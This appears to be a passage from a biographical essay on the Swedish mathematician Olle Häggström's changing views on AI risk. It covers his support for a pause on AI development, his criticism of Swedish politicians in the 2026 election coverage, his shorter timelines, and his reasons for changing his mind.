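He began to reconsider during 2022. He thought stopping the race would be enormously difficult, but so would solving alignment in time, and humanity had to manage at least one of them. In 2021 he had placed most hope in computer scientist Stuart Russell's programme, in which machines learn what people want by observing them. In 2023 he doubted that it avoided the old problems. Developers were mostly training models on human ratings of their answers, a method he had left out of the first edition, and users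 kept finding ways around that training.

Häggström first publicly raised the idea of slowing AI down in a YouTube lecture in mid-December 2022. A week later the researcher Katja Grace published a long argument for doing so, and he stopped worrying that he would look like a "neo-Luddite".

Three months later he signed the pause letter. In the afterword he calls its proposed six-month halt something of a red herring, because most signatories understood that it was neither realistic nor sufficient, and says the real purpose was to draw attention to the risks. Readers could not have known this from the letter, but he was open about it in interviews. Within days he told GU Journal that a pause was not enough, and backed Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite international ban with rules like those against the spread of nuclear weapons. He and Johansson agreed that AI needed legislation, and both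 said they had never spoken to so many journalists.

In January 2026, Häggström took the argument to general readers in an essay in Opulens. In his own English translation, *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (Häggström, 2026), he called AI "the single greatest risk factor for the remainder of the 2020s". He asked legislators to intervene, and Opulens summarized Patrik Stigsson's reply as a rejection of this central demand.

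The essay also describes a podcast conversation with Adam Cwejman, the political editor of Göteborgs-Posten. Häggström thought Cwejman knew the subject unusually well for a journalist, but Cwejman listed the political and market forces behind the race and concluded that "the die is cast". Häggström agreed that the obstacles existed but said nobody should declare them insurmountable before trying. Cwejman's position was close to the one Häggström had published in 2021.

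Häggström resists such fatalism because it can be self-fulfilling. In 2024 he distinguished pessimism about alignment, which is mainly a technical problem, from pessimism about whether people can agree not to build dangerous AI. If companies and countries expect everyone else to race, they have less reason to hold back. He criticised Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, for assuming that China's leaders would never hold back voluntarily and that the United States must therefore race ahead. When a reader asked what evidence he had that they would cooperate, Häggström conceded that there was little evidence either way.

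### Before the 2026 election

Häggström's new message became part of Swedish radio's election coverage in the late summer of 2026. Ekots lördagsintervju, the Saturday interview programme on P1, made three election specials about AI. Häggström argued for international coordination in the first. In the third, on 5 September, the presenter Erika Mårtensson asked representatives of the eight parties in parliament questions that he and other researchers had raised.

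In *Om Sveriges Radios AI-bevakning de senaste dagarna, och civilministerns uppgivenhet* ("On Swedish Radio's AI coverage in recent days, and the civil minister's defeatism"), Häggström (2026) called Mårtensson's work brilliant and gave every politician a failing grade. He complained that Niels Paarup-Petersen of the Centre Party had answered a question about international regulation and a possible pause as though it meant Sweden pausing alone. Erik Slottner, the Christian Democrat minister for public administration, said he did not share the assessment of the risk, and was convinced that nothing could be done if it was correct.

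Two days earlier *Studio Ett* had asked Häggström to grade answers from Slottner and another politician. He told listeners he was a little dismayed by the defeatism of a minister who thought he could only follow the media and the voters. On his blog he called Slottner a pathetic figure. In 2017 the same programme had asked him about a remark by Elon Musk, but now it asked him to judge Swedish politicians' proposals.

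### What he expects now

Häggström wrote in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* in May 2026 that there is a real risk of extinction by the early 2030s, "or perhaps even sooner". He does not predict that it will happen, and compares his position to buying fire insurance. AI progress might stall before machines can overpower people, alignment might turn out to be much easier than expected, or people might stop the race with a moratorium. He argues that opponents of a moratorium are betting on one of the first two and should explain why. But some opponents may accept the risk and fear that a moratorium would give the lead to whoever broke it.

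His dates are now close to those of many people who build AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center", perhaps within a couple of years. At the start of the Morgenbladet profile that Häggström reprinted in November, the reporters cite a new paper whose authors include world-famous AI researchers. It concludes that, according to preliminary evidence, an intelligence explosion could happen soon. The technology has also moved quickly. In 2023 Häggström described models that could handle only small programming tasks. By the spring of 2026, his list of posts shows, he was writing about a Claude model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release and about AI transforming mathematics, his own subject.

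In a video from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi called the claim that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless". She argued that nobody can say what steps a machine would take to build a smarter one, because anyone who knew would already have built it. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replied on 7 November that this argument would rule out concern about any technology that does not yet exist. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

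The reply defeats her general argument but does not establish a date, and he refers readers to the technical literature for that. He gave Sumpter much the same reply in 2013. Both times he quoted the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who observed that a Stone Age planner able to predict the wheel would already know how to build one. Häggström still thinks a technology can be hard to predict without being improbable. But he was agnostic about an intelligence explosion in 2013 and now thinks one may be only a few years away.

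He still believes the future could be very good. The Opulens essay mentions a world of abundance without human labour, provided people solve alignment and politicians prepare redistribution well in advance. Even then, he would want people to decide democratically, before the companies go ahead, whether they want such a world and whether life would keep its meaning if machines did everything.

### Why he changed his mind

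He changed his dates mostly because of new evidence. AlphaZero unsettled him in 2017, and by 2023 language models had been improving faster than he expected for several years. Alignment research had not kept pace, so he changed his advice as well.

Häggström admits that other people influenced him as well. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson became more worried about AI in 2017, Häggström wrote that the opinions of top thinkers affected him even when they added little of substance. In 2023 he noticed that people closer to the leading companies tended to expect the breakthrough sooner. He warned that following opinion was not a satisfactory way to make predictions, and acknowledged that Cotra and Davidson, who were close colleagues, might share some groupthink. Kokotajlo probably influenced when Häggström began to take short timelines seriously, but the case Häggström made in the afterword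 rests mostly on evidence that others can check.

Greater frankness explains more about the change in how he speaks than about the change in his timelines. In 2017 he doubted the evidence for long timelines, but that doesn't mean he believed in short ones, and in 2021 he still allowed for a century or more. During 2022 and early 2023 he thought Yudkowsky should sound less hopeless, to avoid demoralising other researchers. He changed his mind in June 2023, when Chris Olah of Anthropic published a scale of how hard alignment might be, from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine and the Apollo programme in between. Nobody knows where on the scale the problem lies, so Häggström concluded that experts who expect the worst should say so, although in 2017 he had seen good reasons to keep such doubts quiet. If experts keep quiet to protect morale, developers may believe the problem is easier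 than it is and release something dangerous.
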